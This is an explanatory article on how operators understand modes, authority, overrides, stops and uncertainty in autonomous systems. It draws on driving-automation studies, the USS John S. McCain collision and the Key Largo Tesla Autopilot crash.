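# How operators understand authority, override, stop and uncertainty states in autonomous systems

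## The states an operator has to know

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without continuous human control. Examples include self-steering cars, aircraft autopilots, mobile robots and software agents (programs that do multi-step work on a user's behalf). Nearly all of them still depend on people to sit behind the wheel, supervise the flight, repair the robot or approve the agent's next action. An operator is anyone who must respond to the state of such a system, whether a driver, pilot, remote supervisor, maintenance worker or user of a software agent. Operators need to know several things about the system's current state, and a wrong belief about any of them can make a sensible action dangerous.

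### A robot standing in an aisle

Suppose a mobile robot has stopped halfway down a warehouse aisle with a pallet on its forks, and a worker wants to pick up a carton that has fallen in front of it. The robot may have broken down or finished its job, or it may be waiting for another robot to clear the junction. These can all look the same from the aisle. Before reaching for the carton, the worker needs to know who is controlling the robot, what an input such as a button press will do, whether the robot will stay still, and how reliable its information about its surroundings is.

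An operator has to know the robot's mode, which determines what the robot does and how it interprets an input. In an automatic mode, a warehouse robot might follow orders from dispatch software, while in a manual mode it moves only as long as someone holds down a key on a handheld control. A button that starts the robot moving in automatic mode may do nothing in manual mode.

Authority describes who controls each of a robot's functions at a given moment, that is, whose commands take effect. It can differ between functions because people and automation often share control. A remote supervisor might choose the robot's route while the on-board software controls the brakes. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes a test car with an assisted mode that normally controlled both speed and steering. When the car could not detect the lane markings,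 the assisted mode stayed on and kept controlling speed, but authority over steering passed to the driver.

An override is an operator's input that displaces the automation's command, for one function or for all of them, with or without switching the automation off. A disengagement stops the automation from performing a function until someone engages it again. With ordinary cruise control, a driver who presses the accelerator to overtake a lorry overrides the set speed, and the car returns to that speed once the driver releases the pedal. In the test car of Kim and colleagues, drivers could disengage the assisted mode with a long press on the accelerator, the brake pedal or a button on the steering wheel. To leave the car's more automated mode, they had to hold down two steering-wheel buttons together. The experimenters told drivers not to touch the brake or the wheel in that mode, for safety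 reasons, because a hidden driver in the back seat was simulating the automation. The arrangement shows how much the right input can depend on the mode, but it is weak evidence of how cars on sale work.

Whether a stationary robot can start moving again without human action depends on why it stopped. A person triggers an emergency stop to avert danger, and someone must reset it before anyone can restart the machine. A safeguard or safety function triggers a protective stop, for example when a scanner detects a person in the robot's path, and on some machines this stop ends without human action. A robot waiting at a junction is under neither kind of stop. It is still carrying out its task and will move when the junction clears. Automated vehicles have a related state called the minimal risk condition, a stable state that a vehicle tries to reach when it cannot continue its trip, such as being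 halted on the shoulder.

An uncertainty state is the system's estimate of how reliable its current perception and decisions are. For example, the robot's software might have only a rough estimate of its position after someone rearranges the shelves, and a light or message may or may not indicate this to the worker. The uncertainty state reflects only the uncertainty that the software detects. If the scanner misses a crouching person, the robot may show no uncertainty, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the system has detected everything that matters.

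### Mode errors, from the text editor to the flight deck

Much of this is invisible from outside, so the worker has to rely on a mental model, an internal account of how the system behaves that is used to predict what it will do. Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues (2020), in *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving*, point out that a mental model need not be technically correct as long as its owner understands how the system functions. The worker has to know that this robot may set off again when the way is clear, but doesn't need to know anything about laser scanners.

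Research on what happens when operators do not know a system's state began with simpler machines. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 cases in which people did something they had not intended. He called one group mode errors, after text editors that had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while the program was in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. A mode error is an action that suits the mode the operator believes is active but not the actual one. Norman attributed these errors to the person misclassifying the situation, since the person carries out the intended action correctly. He included aircraft autopilots and digital watches among the devices whose buttons and displays change their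 meaning with the mode.

A text editor of that kind changes mode when its user does something. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots, argued that cockpit automation no longer fit this description. Their best-known paper on the subject appeared in 1995, and an earlier version appears in a NASA report, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. Their main example is the flight management system, a computer that pilots can program to fly the aircraft from takeoff to landing. The system offered at least five methods of changing altitude. It could also change mode without an immediate command from the crew, because the aircraft had reached a preprogrammed altitude or because the automation was keeping it out of an unsafe configuration.

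With a device that only reacts to commands, a confused user has to do something before any harm follows, which is an error of commission. When automation runs for hours and switches modes along the way, the operator can also go wrong by doing nothing, because the moment to intervene passes unnoticed. Sarter and Woods call this an error of omission, which the text editor hardly allowed. They therefore shifted attention from isolated wrong actions to mode awareness, a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what the automation does.

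Even a deliberate command could have an effect that the pilot did not foresee. Sarter and Woods use the 1990 crash at Bangalore as their example. There were at least three ways to enter a mode called OPEN DESCENT, in which the engines go to idle and the aircraft holds its speed by pitching down. One was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was already levelling off towards the previous target. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot did this within 200 feet of that target, did not expect it to change the mode, and so had little reason to check the display that would have shown the change. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact. This account of what the pilot expected is plausible, but it is inferred from the sequence of events.

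Their simulator experiment gives firmer evidence about what pilots knew. Twenty airline pilots flew a mission with events designed to test their understanding of the automation. During an aborted takeoff, 65% did not realize that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Some could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing but had failed to use that knowledge when they needed it; Sarter and Woods call such knowledge inert. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had been trying to follow standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. The pilots also had trouble anticipating what the automation would do, and only five knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon a landing, was available.

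These figures come from a part-task simulator and from flight decks of the early 1990s, and the scenario concentrated on difficult moments, so they do not measure how often pilots lose track of modes on an ordinary flight. They show that trained professionals can misread automation they use at work, and that pilots who can recite the modes may still fail to recognise them under pressure. Sarter and Woods traced the problem to faulty mental models and to displays that reveal too little of what the automation is doing.

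### Two levels of driving automation

Drivers now face a version of the same problem, usually with far less training than pilots. The standard vocabulary comes from SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation under all conditions). Research on drivers' confusion mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3.

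At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system. Kurpiers and colleagues explain that the system cannot detect all of its own limits and errors, so the driver may have to step in without warning. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The driver may then read or watch a film, but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. By definition, a Level 3 system detects when it is reaching its limits. Kim and colleagues add that the driver must still be able to take control in an emergency if the system fails.

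Level 2 and Level 3 driving feel much the same. The car steers, brakes and accelerates in both, but the duties of the person in the driver's seat differ. Drivers also can't reliably tell the level from whether they may take their hands off the wheel, since some Level 2 systems allow this while leaving them responsible for the driving task. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, note that both levels were by then on sale to the public, even in the same vehicle. A driver's duties can therefore change back and forth within a single trip.

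Kurpiers and colleagues divide mode awareness in such a car into knowing which modes exist and what they do, and knowing which mode is active now. Plum and Shi, who credit them with the distinction, call these type 1 and type 2. A driver who has never learned that Level 2 requires constant watching lacks type 1 awareness. One who knows the rules for both levels but thinks Level 3 is active when the car is in Level 2 lacks type 2 awareness. Kurpiers and colleagues regard type 2 as the part most at risk when one vehicle offers several levels.

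Either gap can produce mode confusion, a mistaken belief about which mode is active or how it behaves. A mode error is something the operator does or fails to do because of that belief. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* makes the same distinction. A driver can be confused for several minutes without committing an error if nothing happens that calls for a response.

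In September 2022, Kim and colleagues had sixteen people drive a test car on a highway in Gothenburg. Some drivers switched off Level 2 by accident, and some were unsure which mode they were in after leaving Level 3. The study shows that these errors occur, but it had only sixteen drivers and simulated the automation, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

Researchers use these words in different ways. Some reserve "mode confusion" for drivers who understand the modes but misidentify the active one. Kim and colleagues use it for a range of interaction problems, including drivers who know what the mode demands of them and do something else. That definition is too broad to be useful here because it groups drivers who don't know what to do with drivers who know but choose not to do it. The vocabulary may take a while to settle. In April 2026, Plum and Shi still described their survey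 of the competing definitions, *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving*, as work in progress.

### Texting at the wheel

Plum and Shi use an example to show the harm in confusing ignorance with choice. A driver is using a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. The driver's spouse sends a text, and the driver picks up the phone, reads the message and replies.

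A driver who texts while Level 2 is active may think the car is in Level 3, where texting would be permissible. That is a mode error. But the driver may instead know that Level 2 is active, know what it requires, and decide that the reply is worth the risk. Plum and Shi class this as misuse, since the driver's mode awareness is intact. Their wider argument leaves room for a case in between, where the driver correctly names the mode but wrongly supposes that a Level 2 system can handle anything on the road ahead. This driver has sound type 2 awareness but lacks sound type 1 awareness.

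A clearer mode display might help a driver who mistook which level of automation was active. It would do little for a driver who misunderstands what Level 2 means and needs better instruction, and nothing for one who has weighed the risk and accepted it. A cabin camera would record the same behaviour from all three drivers, which is one reason awareness is hard to infer from what people do.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to let the system support one in situations of uncertainty and potential danger, and it can differ from what an operator knows about the system. Kurpiers and colleagues describe drivers who know their duties but stop watching the road because they trust the system too much. They find it ironic that the more reliably a system works, the less often its users meet the limits they have been told about, and the easier those limits are to neglect. Such a driver may text without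 any sense of taking a risk, so it would be unfair to call the behaviour a deliberate gamble. It is still misuse in their sense, because it relies on the system beyond its functional limits.

Situation awareness covers the vehicle's surroundings, the state of the automation and the driver's own responsibilities. Kurpiers and colleagues treat mode awareness as the part of situation awareness that excludes the surroundings. A driver who knows that Level 2 is active but has not noticed the stationary lorry ahead has mode awareness but lacks situation awareness.

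Finally, distraction is a shift of attention and need not involve any false belief about the system. A driver whose phone lights up may well look at it before deciding to read the message. Distraction can still lead to confusion, because a driver who is looking at the phone when the car drops from Level 3 to Level 2 may miss the change and keep typing, believing the car is still responsible for watching the road.

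## Who is in control, and how control changes hands

When a car drops from Level 3 to Level 2, the driver must watch the road again, though the car keeps steering. People would ordinarily say the driver is "back in control", a phrase that covers several different things. Control, in the narrow sense, means whose steering or braking is moving the vehicle now. Authority determines whose command prevails if the driver and the car disagree. Ability is whether either could do the task in the present conditions, and responsibility is who must answer for it.

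Frank Flemisch and colleagues analysed how authority, ability, responsibility and control fit together in a 2012 paper on shared and cooperative control. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) summarises part of that analysis in three links: responsibility motivates control, control brings responsibility, and ability makes control possible. Lu and colleagues infer that a driver who is controlling the car must also be watching the road. *Who's in charge?* (Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) draws on another part of the 2012 paper, about the authority to change who has control. In that part, the human may move control in either direction, but the machine may only propose a change.

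In a well-designed system the four would mostly coincide. The table gives some situations in which they do not.

| Situation | Who is acting | Whose command prevails | Who is able | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Level 2 car holds its lane while the driver watches | Car | Driver's | Both | Driver |
| The same car steers towards a motorcyclist it has not detected | Car | Driver's | Driver | Driver |
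| A driver has a heart attack with no automation active | Nobody | Driver's | Automation, if the car has it | Driver, in name |
| A ship's steering has moved to another console and nobody has noticed | Nobody | The other console's | The person at the other console | Helmsman |

The second row describes the standard worry about Level 2, which is that the driver has the authority and the duty to intervene but may not act in time after doing little for the past hour. In the last row, a competent helmsman who has been ordered to steer is turning a wheel that no longer moves the rudder.

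### One function at a time

The published levels of driving automation do not always show who has authority over which function. *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* points out that such schemes count how many functions a car automates without identifying which ones. Its main commercial example is the Tesla Model S of the late 2010s. Pulling a lever once switched on adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and pulling it twice in quick succession added automatic steering. If the car registered only one of the two pulls, the driver could stop steering in the mistaken belief that the car had taken over.

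That example involves traded control, in which one party at a time performs a given function. In shared control, the person and the machine perform it together. For example, a motor in the steering wheel may push gently towards the centre of the lane, and the driver can go along with the push or resist it. Lu and colleagues note that the usual levels of automation leave out shared control because they describe driving as something one party takes over from the other. Shared control keeps the driver physically involved, which may prevent some of the loss of awareness that comes with only supervising.

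*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in a driving simulator in Delft. Twenty-four drivers wearing virtual-reality headsets steered at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-way rural road with oncoming traffic, overtaking slower vehicles. With shared control, driver and automation could both apply force to the wheel at any time. With traded control, a push by the driver of more than 0.2 newton-metres cut the automation's share to zero, and the automation returned gradually after the push had stayed below that threshold for a second. In every automated run, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the motorcyclist if the driver had not intervened.

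Drivers reacted faster, used less peak force and kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist under shared control than under traded control. The difference in reaction time needs some caution, because the team took the driver's response to begin when the two steering forces came into conflict under shared control, but when authority changed hands under traded control. This does not affect the time to collision, though the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.03).

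Drivers also rated shared control higher for having enough control, understanding the car and working together with it. The team had made no predictions about these exploratory comparisons and did not correct for the number of tests. As the team did predict, the more the driver's force and the automation's force opposed each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions, although the automation was following a prerecorded path and took no account of intentions. The team also predicted that slower reactions would go with a weaker feeling of control, but they went with a stronger one. Drivers' reports of being in control are therefore a doubtful guide to how quickly they can take action.

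The participants were mostly students and researchers aged 23 to 36, and the traded version had none of the warnings that a production car would give. George and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a trial of their method and do not claim that shared control is better in general. The experiment does show a problem specific to shared control. Some participants felt that the steering force was taking control from them, and a driver who first feels resistance in the wheel cannot tell whether the automation will give way.

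### Sorting the transfers

Lu and colleagues sort transfers of control into six types, according to whether the transfer is required, who starts it, and who is in control afterwards.

| Who starts it | Who is in control afterwards | Required? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | No | Switching off adaptive cruise control on a quiet motorway |
| Driver | Driver | Yes | Taking over after spotting a failure that the car did not report |
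| Driver | Automation | No | Switching on adaptive cruise control |
| Driver | Automation | Yes | Handing over because of sudden illness |
| Automation | Driver | Yes | A takeover request when the car reaches its operating limits |
| Automation | Automation | Yes | Emergency braking when the driver fails to react |

Three yes-or-no questions would yield eight types, but Lu and colleagues leave out two because they hold that automation never starts an optional transfer. In their view, its software follows built-in rules and has no preferences to act on. The last row conflicts with the principle that a machine may only propose a change of control. Lu and colleagues accept that principle for most purposes but make an exception when a person would get hurt if the automation did nothing.

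The classification helps identify which transfers are dangerous. A driver who decides to take the wheel is usually ready to drive, but one who receives a takeover request in the middle of a film may not be. The party giving up control therefore has to make sure that the other can accept it. This also applies to a driver handing over to automation, which may be unable to cope with snow. Lu and colleagues observe that most experiments on transfers have studied takeover requests.

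Their scheme describes completed transfers in hindsight and deliberately leaves out failed attempts and mode errors. Those matter here, so it helps to ask also whether anyone announced the transfer and whether the receiving party acknowledged it. The new controller may not know that it has the job unless someone announces the transfer, and the old controller cannot know that it is safe to let go until the new one acknowledges it. The Tesla driver in the earlier example requested a transfer and then behaved as if the car had accepted it. Acknowledgements also differ in how much they show. A hand on the steering wheel shows that the driver can reach it, but not that the driver has looked at the road.

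### Feeling responsible

Even after the driver and the car have both confirmed a transfer of control, the driver can be unsure which responsibilities were transferred. Novakazi and colleagues found this in an on-road study in the San Francisco Bay Area in June 2019. Twenty drivers aged 22 to 62 each spent about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic in a modified Volvo XC90 with two modes. One was a Level 2 system that drivers could switch on whenever they liked. The other simulated Level 4, in which the car does all the driving under certain conditions and the driver has no duty to supervise. As in the Gothenburg test car, a hidden driver did the driving.

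The Level 4 mode had a fairly explicit handover. In dense traffic, the car signalled with a sound and a visual message that it could take over, and the driver accepted with a long press on a steering-wheel button. The steering wheel then locked, the instrument display changed its appearance, and the centre screen offered apps such as YouTube. When traffic thinned out, the car prompted the driver to take over again within a minute. Before setting off, the drivers had received spoken and written explanations of what each mode did and who was responsible in it.

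In interviews after the drive, only two of the twenty drivers described responsibility as the study defined it, with the driver responsible in Level 2 and the vehicle in Level 4. Most felt responsible in both. Ten said that sitting in the driver's seat made them feel responsible during Level 4, and four mentioned being able to switch the system on and off. In Level 2, nine linked their responsibility to still monitoring and steering. But the steering support also made drivers feel they were sharing control with the car, or even competing with it, and some thought the system performed so well that it did not need them. Many overlooked the hands-on-wheel reminder icon until a chime drew their attention to it.

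Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers generally felt less responsible the more control the system exerted, and that only 10% of participants understood the modes and their responsibility correctly. The second conclusion seems too strong. A person may know that the car is driving and still feel morally answerable for what it does, particularly after having switched it on, so feeling more responsible than the mode requires need not mean misunderstanding the mode. It is also less dangerous than feeling too little responsibility, because a driver who feels responsible in Level 4 gives up some rest, whereas one who feels relieved of responsibility in Level 2 may stop watching the road. In the researchers' count, no reason for feeling less responsible in Level 2 came from more than one participant.

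All twenty participants were new to the car, so the study cannot show how these feelings change over months of use. George and colleagues told drivers to expect failures and to intervene, and found high ratings of responsibility under both shared and traded control. Together, the two studies suggest that drivers readily accept responsibility when someone assigns it to them, but find it harder to judge when they may give it up.

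### The USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019) attributes the start of the emergency to a "perceived loss of steering". The steering still worked, but control of it had moved to another console a few feet away.

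The bridge had a helm station, where a sailor steered, and a lee helm station, which could take over the throttles. Both used touch screens that the Navy had installed about a year earlier. Another steering position, aft steering, was for emergencies. According to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official account by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the captain had ordered the steering into backup manual mode at about 4:36. In that mode any station could take control of steering or propulsion without permission or acknowledgement from the station that had it.

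At about 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was having trouble steering against the current while also adjusting the speed. He ordered the lee helmsman to take the throttles and the helmsman to keep the steering. During the change, someone on watch also moved the steering to the lee helm. According to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, the transfer probably began at the lee helm station, without any action by the helmsman. At about 5:21 the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. His wheel had no effect because the lee helm now had the steering, but he and everyone who heard him were wrong about the reason. The ship had needed a little right rudder to hold its course against the current, and without it the bow began to swing left, towards the tanker.

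The transfer had also separated the two throttles, which were normally "ganged" so that moving one moved both. The Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* recounts that when the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman pulled back only the throttle for the left propeller. The right propeller kept its speed, which made the ship turn faster. The lee helmsman had reason to think he was slowing both propellers, and the rest of the bridge team was not checking how he carried out his orders.

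Control of the steering then moved several more times. Aft steering had control at about 5:23, the helmsman took it back about 15 seconds later, and aft steering soon had it again. The rudder then swung 33 degrees to the left, and the official accounts differ on why. Singapore's investigators describe a deliberate test of the steering. The NTSB calls the movement inadvertent, and the Naval Safety Command explains that the aft station's rudder control was already set to 33 degrees left, which the sailor who took over there did not know. The crew applied right rudder when the tanker was only seconds away.

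The displays gave different information for each control. The bridge screens showed which station had the steering and whether the throttles were ganged, but both indications were easy to miss, judging by the replica described in ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls*. The journalists built it from manuals, photographs and interviews, including one with a sailor who had stood watch on the McCain. Consoles and software varied from ship to ship and the journalists had to estimate some settings, so the replica is better evidence of the general design than of what was on each screen at 5:21. The NTSB, in a passage quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, noted that touch-screen throttles gave the lee helmsman nothing to feel when the two settings no longer matched. At the aft station, the indicator showed the rudder position, which the sailor there did not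 know.

The captain had come to distrust the new system because it kept reporting steering faults, most of them false alarms, and he often ordered backup manual mode to avoid some of the automated functions, according to the shipping news site gCaptain. But that mode also removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control, as the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains.

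In Lu and colleagues' terms, the captain ordered an optional transfer of one function, but the crew transferred two. His spoken order partly served as an announcement, though the Navy's own inquiry faulted him for making an unplanned change without clear notification, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS McCain Collision*. Nobody announced or acknowledged the transfer of steering, which was the part that mattered. A required confirmation at the helm would probably have exposed the mistake at once.

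The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had left the crew with poor training and inadequate procedures. The written procedures on the bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica puts more weight on the design and questions whether any amount of training could have been enough. The evidence is consistent with both explanations, and the NTSB itself found that the touch-screen design made the errors more likely. Training could certainly have helped in one respect, because pressing an emergency override button on the bridge console would have restored the steering and probably avoided the collision. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that the Navy planned to put physical throttles on the destroyers with this system, beginning in the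 summer of 2020.

### Alert pilots and a robot at a police cordon

On the McCain, a transfer of control went unannounced, but an announcement can also mislead. Garmin Autoland is an emergency system that can land an aircraft when the pilot cannot. In December 2025 it reportedly landed one while announcing that the pilot was incapacitated, although the pilots were alert. If so, the announcement correctly implied that the automation was in control but was wrong about the pilots' ability to fly. An air traffic controller who hears that the pilot is incapacitated will clear the airspace, which is right in either case, but may also assume that nobody on board can answer the radio or take back control. Announcing that the automation is flying and that the pilots' condition is unknown would avoid suggesting this.

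On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were dealing with a possible weapons incident when a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove into the area they had closed. It did not respond to officers' warnings to turn back, according to Geo News (2026), relaying a report by the local station 12 News. The police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove the robot, and it left in a truck. DoorDash said the robot had "stopped and waited safely".

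Geo News wrote that the robot "refused" to leave, but its account does not indicate that the software could recognise an officer's order as an order. The police had a legal role at the scene but no authority in the sense used here, because their commands could not affect the robot. The company had that authority but apparently did not use it remotely, since a technician had to move the robot on site. It would help an officer behind a cordon to know how to make the robot stop or leave, or who could do so at once.

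Reaching a person at the company may not be enough either, because remote staff can have very different powers. In remote driving, a person elsewhere takes control, steering and braking over a live connection, so an officer on the phone could ask that person to reverse the vehicle out of the street. In remote advice, the software stays in control and keeps driving while a person supplies information or suggests a course of action, perhaps by answering a question from the vehicle. An adviser might recommend a route away from the scene but would have to wait to see whether the vehicle takes it.

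It is less clear who has authority when an adviser can do more than inform, for example by drawing a path for the vehicle to follow. If the vehicle's software is allowed to reject the path, such as when it detects an obstacle that the adviser cannot see, the software has final authority over how the vehicle moves. The adviser has authority over the route if the software must comply, even though the software still steers and brakes.

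## What happens when a person overrides the automation

A person at the controls gets an immediate response, unlike a remote adviser, but can still be wrong about how their input has affected the automation.

An intervention can have five results. The automation may yield briefly and then resume, as cruise control does when a driver speeds up to overtake. It may yield one function and keep the others. For example, a driver who turns the wheel may take over the steering while the car still manages its speed. The automation may also disengage, resist by staying active and working against the input, or ignore the input and continue unchanged.

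When an operator presses or pushes a control, the automation can yield briefly, switch off, resist, or do a mixture of these, and the operator may be unable to tell which while the override lasts. A driver pressing the accelerator feels the car speed up whether cruise control has yielded for a moment or switched off. The driver can feel the difference only after releasing the pedal, when the car either returns to its set speed or slows down. Resistance is easy to notice when it comes as a force in the steering wheel, but harder to notice in an aircraft whose autopilot can counter the pilot by moving a different part of the tail.

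### Brake, steering wheel and accelerator

*Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2024) examines the owner's manuals of nine partially automated (Level 2) cars, each from a different brand, model years 2021 to 2023. All nine cars combined adaptive cruise control with lane keeping, which helps to steer. The table shows what a driver's input does when both systems are on.

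| Driver's input | Speed and distance control | Steering assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing the brake | Switches off in all nine cars | Switches off in five of the nine |
| Turning the steering wheel | Stays on in all nine cars | Switches off in five of the nine |
| Pressing the accelerator | Yields while the pedal is down; in about half the cars, a long press switches it off | Stays on in some cars; a long press switches it off in others |

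Braking therefore gives the driver full control in some cars but leaves the steering assistance on in others. Where lane keeping "stays on" when the driver turns the wheel against it, the driver is steering, but the car pulls on the wheel again once the driver relaxes. The inventory covers only one model from each brand, and manufacturers may have changed how these cars behave since.

### What 838 drivers expected

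Kim and colleagues also asked drivers what they thought would happen. They ran an online survey from December 2022 to February 2023 and kept 838 of 926 responses after removing incomplete and hurried ones. About 84% of respondents lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Just over half had used adaptive cruise control and about a third had used lane keeping, but 528 said they knew little or nothing about driving automation.

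The survey had seven scenarios. In three, the driver of a partially automated (Level 2) car pressed the brake, turned the wheel or pressed the accelerator. Three more repeated those inputs in a conditionally automated (Level 3) car, and in the last one a Level 3 car issued a takeover request. After each scenario, respondents chose whether the driver or the car would mainly control speed, distance and steering. The table gives the percentages who chose the driver.

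| Scenario | Speed | Distance | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, brake | 87.4% | 84.8% | 76.9% |
| Level 2, steering wheel | 46.1% | 47.1% | 93.9% |
| Level 2, accelerator | 86.4% | 73.0% | 44.4% |
| Level 3, brake | 82.8% | 74.1% | 51.9% |
| Level 3, steering wheel | 43.4% | 43.4% | 85.4% |
| Level 3, accelerator | 82.3% | 67.3% | 40.8% |
| Level 3, takeover request | Over 90% | Over 90% | Over 90% |

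Most people expected to control whatever their input directly affected, but they disagreed about who would control the rest. Almost everyone (93.9%) thought the driver would be steering after turning the wheel in Level 2, although only five of the nine cars switch lane keeping off when this happens. About 46% thought the driver would control speed, although all nine cars leave speed to the automation.

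Relying on assistance that has switched off is more dangerous than expecting to control something the car still controls. A driver who wrongly expects to control the speed will probably be watching it, but may be surprised when the car accelerates into a gap. About one respondent in eight made the more dangerous mistake of expecting a Level 2 car to keep controlling speed after the driver pressed the brake, which none of the nine cars does. Nearly a quarter expected it to keep steering, which would be wrong in five of them.

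Respondents more often expected the car to keep driving in Level 3 than in Level 2. Only about half thought that pressing the brake in Level 3 would leave them to steer, compared with three-quarters in Level 2. In Level 2, more than 99% would keep their hands on the wheel after any intervention. In Level 3, 34% would not do so after braking, 40% after pressing the accelerator, and 23% even after turning the wheel. Respondents agreed much more about takeover requests, after which only about 5% would keep their hands off the wheel.

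Respondents agreed less about how to accept such a request. They could choose several actions, and 73% chose putting their hands on the wheel, 55% pressing the brake, 46% turning the wheel and 34% pressing a button. Drivers of the Gothenburg test car left its more automated mode by holding down two buttons, so most of these actions would have left the automation on.

On average, fewer than 3% of answers to each question were "I don't know". Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of confidence, which seems doubtful because the survey did not ask how sure respondents were, and people filling in an online form may well guess. An even split between "the driver" and "the car" could come from two groups with firm but opposite beliefs, or from many people with no belief. Either way, designers cannot count on drivers to start with the right expectation.

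The survey has other limits. It described a generic car, so no answer was right for every respondent's own vehicle, and few respondents had used Level 3. Before the scenarios, respondents read that certain actions "may disengage" the automation, which could have made them more likely to choose the driver. The word "mainly" is also ambiguous. Lane keeping in many cars only assists a driver whose hands must stay on the wheel, so a respondent could reasonably say that the driver is mainly steering even while the assistance is on. The 93.9% may therefore include many people who understood the system correctly. This ambiguity affects the findings about speed after a turn of the wheel less, because adaptive cruise control manages speed fully. Some respondents may also have pictured the moment of pressing a pedal and others the moment after releasing it, and for the accelerator the right answer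 differs between the two.

### A foot on the accelerator in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

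The cruise control had limited the car to 45 mph because the road was not a highway. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator to go faster. This overrode the limit for as long as he held the pedal down, while the automatic steering continued. After six seconds of override, the car displays a message that the cruise control will not brake. McGee's car displayed it about 66 seconds before the collision. No further alert followed until Autopilot aborted, 1.65 seconds before impact.

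In the final approach to the junction, McGee controlled the speed and had his hand on the wheel, but the car was still steering. The parties disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when a collision is imminent. They agreed that neither emergency braking nor the collision warning activated, although both could work at up to 90 mph. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV.

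In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) offered another reason why the car did not brake. It argued that emergency braking systems in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that the car had detected the SUV in a "shadow mode" that collected data but could not operate the brakes. Tesla had an obvious interest in this explanation, but if it is correct, the emergency braking might not have reacted to the SUV even with McGee's foot off the pedal. The override would still have mattered, because it allowed the car to reach the junction 17 mph faster.

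According to the plaintiffs, McGee believed that the car would keep to its lane, avoid crashes and stop for a parked car. He also testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that it would not stop for stop signs, and that driving safely was his responsibility. A person can know that driving safely is his job and still count on the car to catch a mistake. But these beliefs were about Autopilot in general, and they do not establish what he thought pressing the accelerator would do. He told the police at the scene that he had "been using cruise control", which may mean that he thought it was still controlling the speed, but may equally have been a loose description of the trip.

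Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that the judge relied on this testimony in refusing to assume that McGee alone was responsible. The judge also let the claim of inadequate warnings go to trial, partly because drivers might have trouble learning Autopilot's risks from the manual on the car's touchscreen.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

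The plaintiffs' design case concerned three missing features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The verdict therefore does not settle whether it was bad design for the accelerator to suspend one function but leave the steering on. But Tesla's defence raised the question of what a driver should expect, arguing that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go'". *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that ordinary consumers who were steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take control back.

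Kim and colleagues' survey partly supports this argument. In the survey, 73% of respondents expected the driver to manage the distance to other vehicles after pressing the accelerator in Level 2, but about a quarter expected the car to do it. The survey did not include a question about a parked car at the end of a road, so the evidence is indirect. Still, some drivers evidently do not think that requesting more speed with the accelerator means giving up the car's protection.

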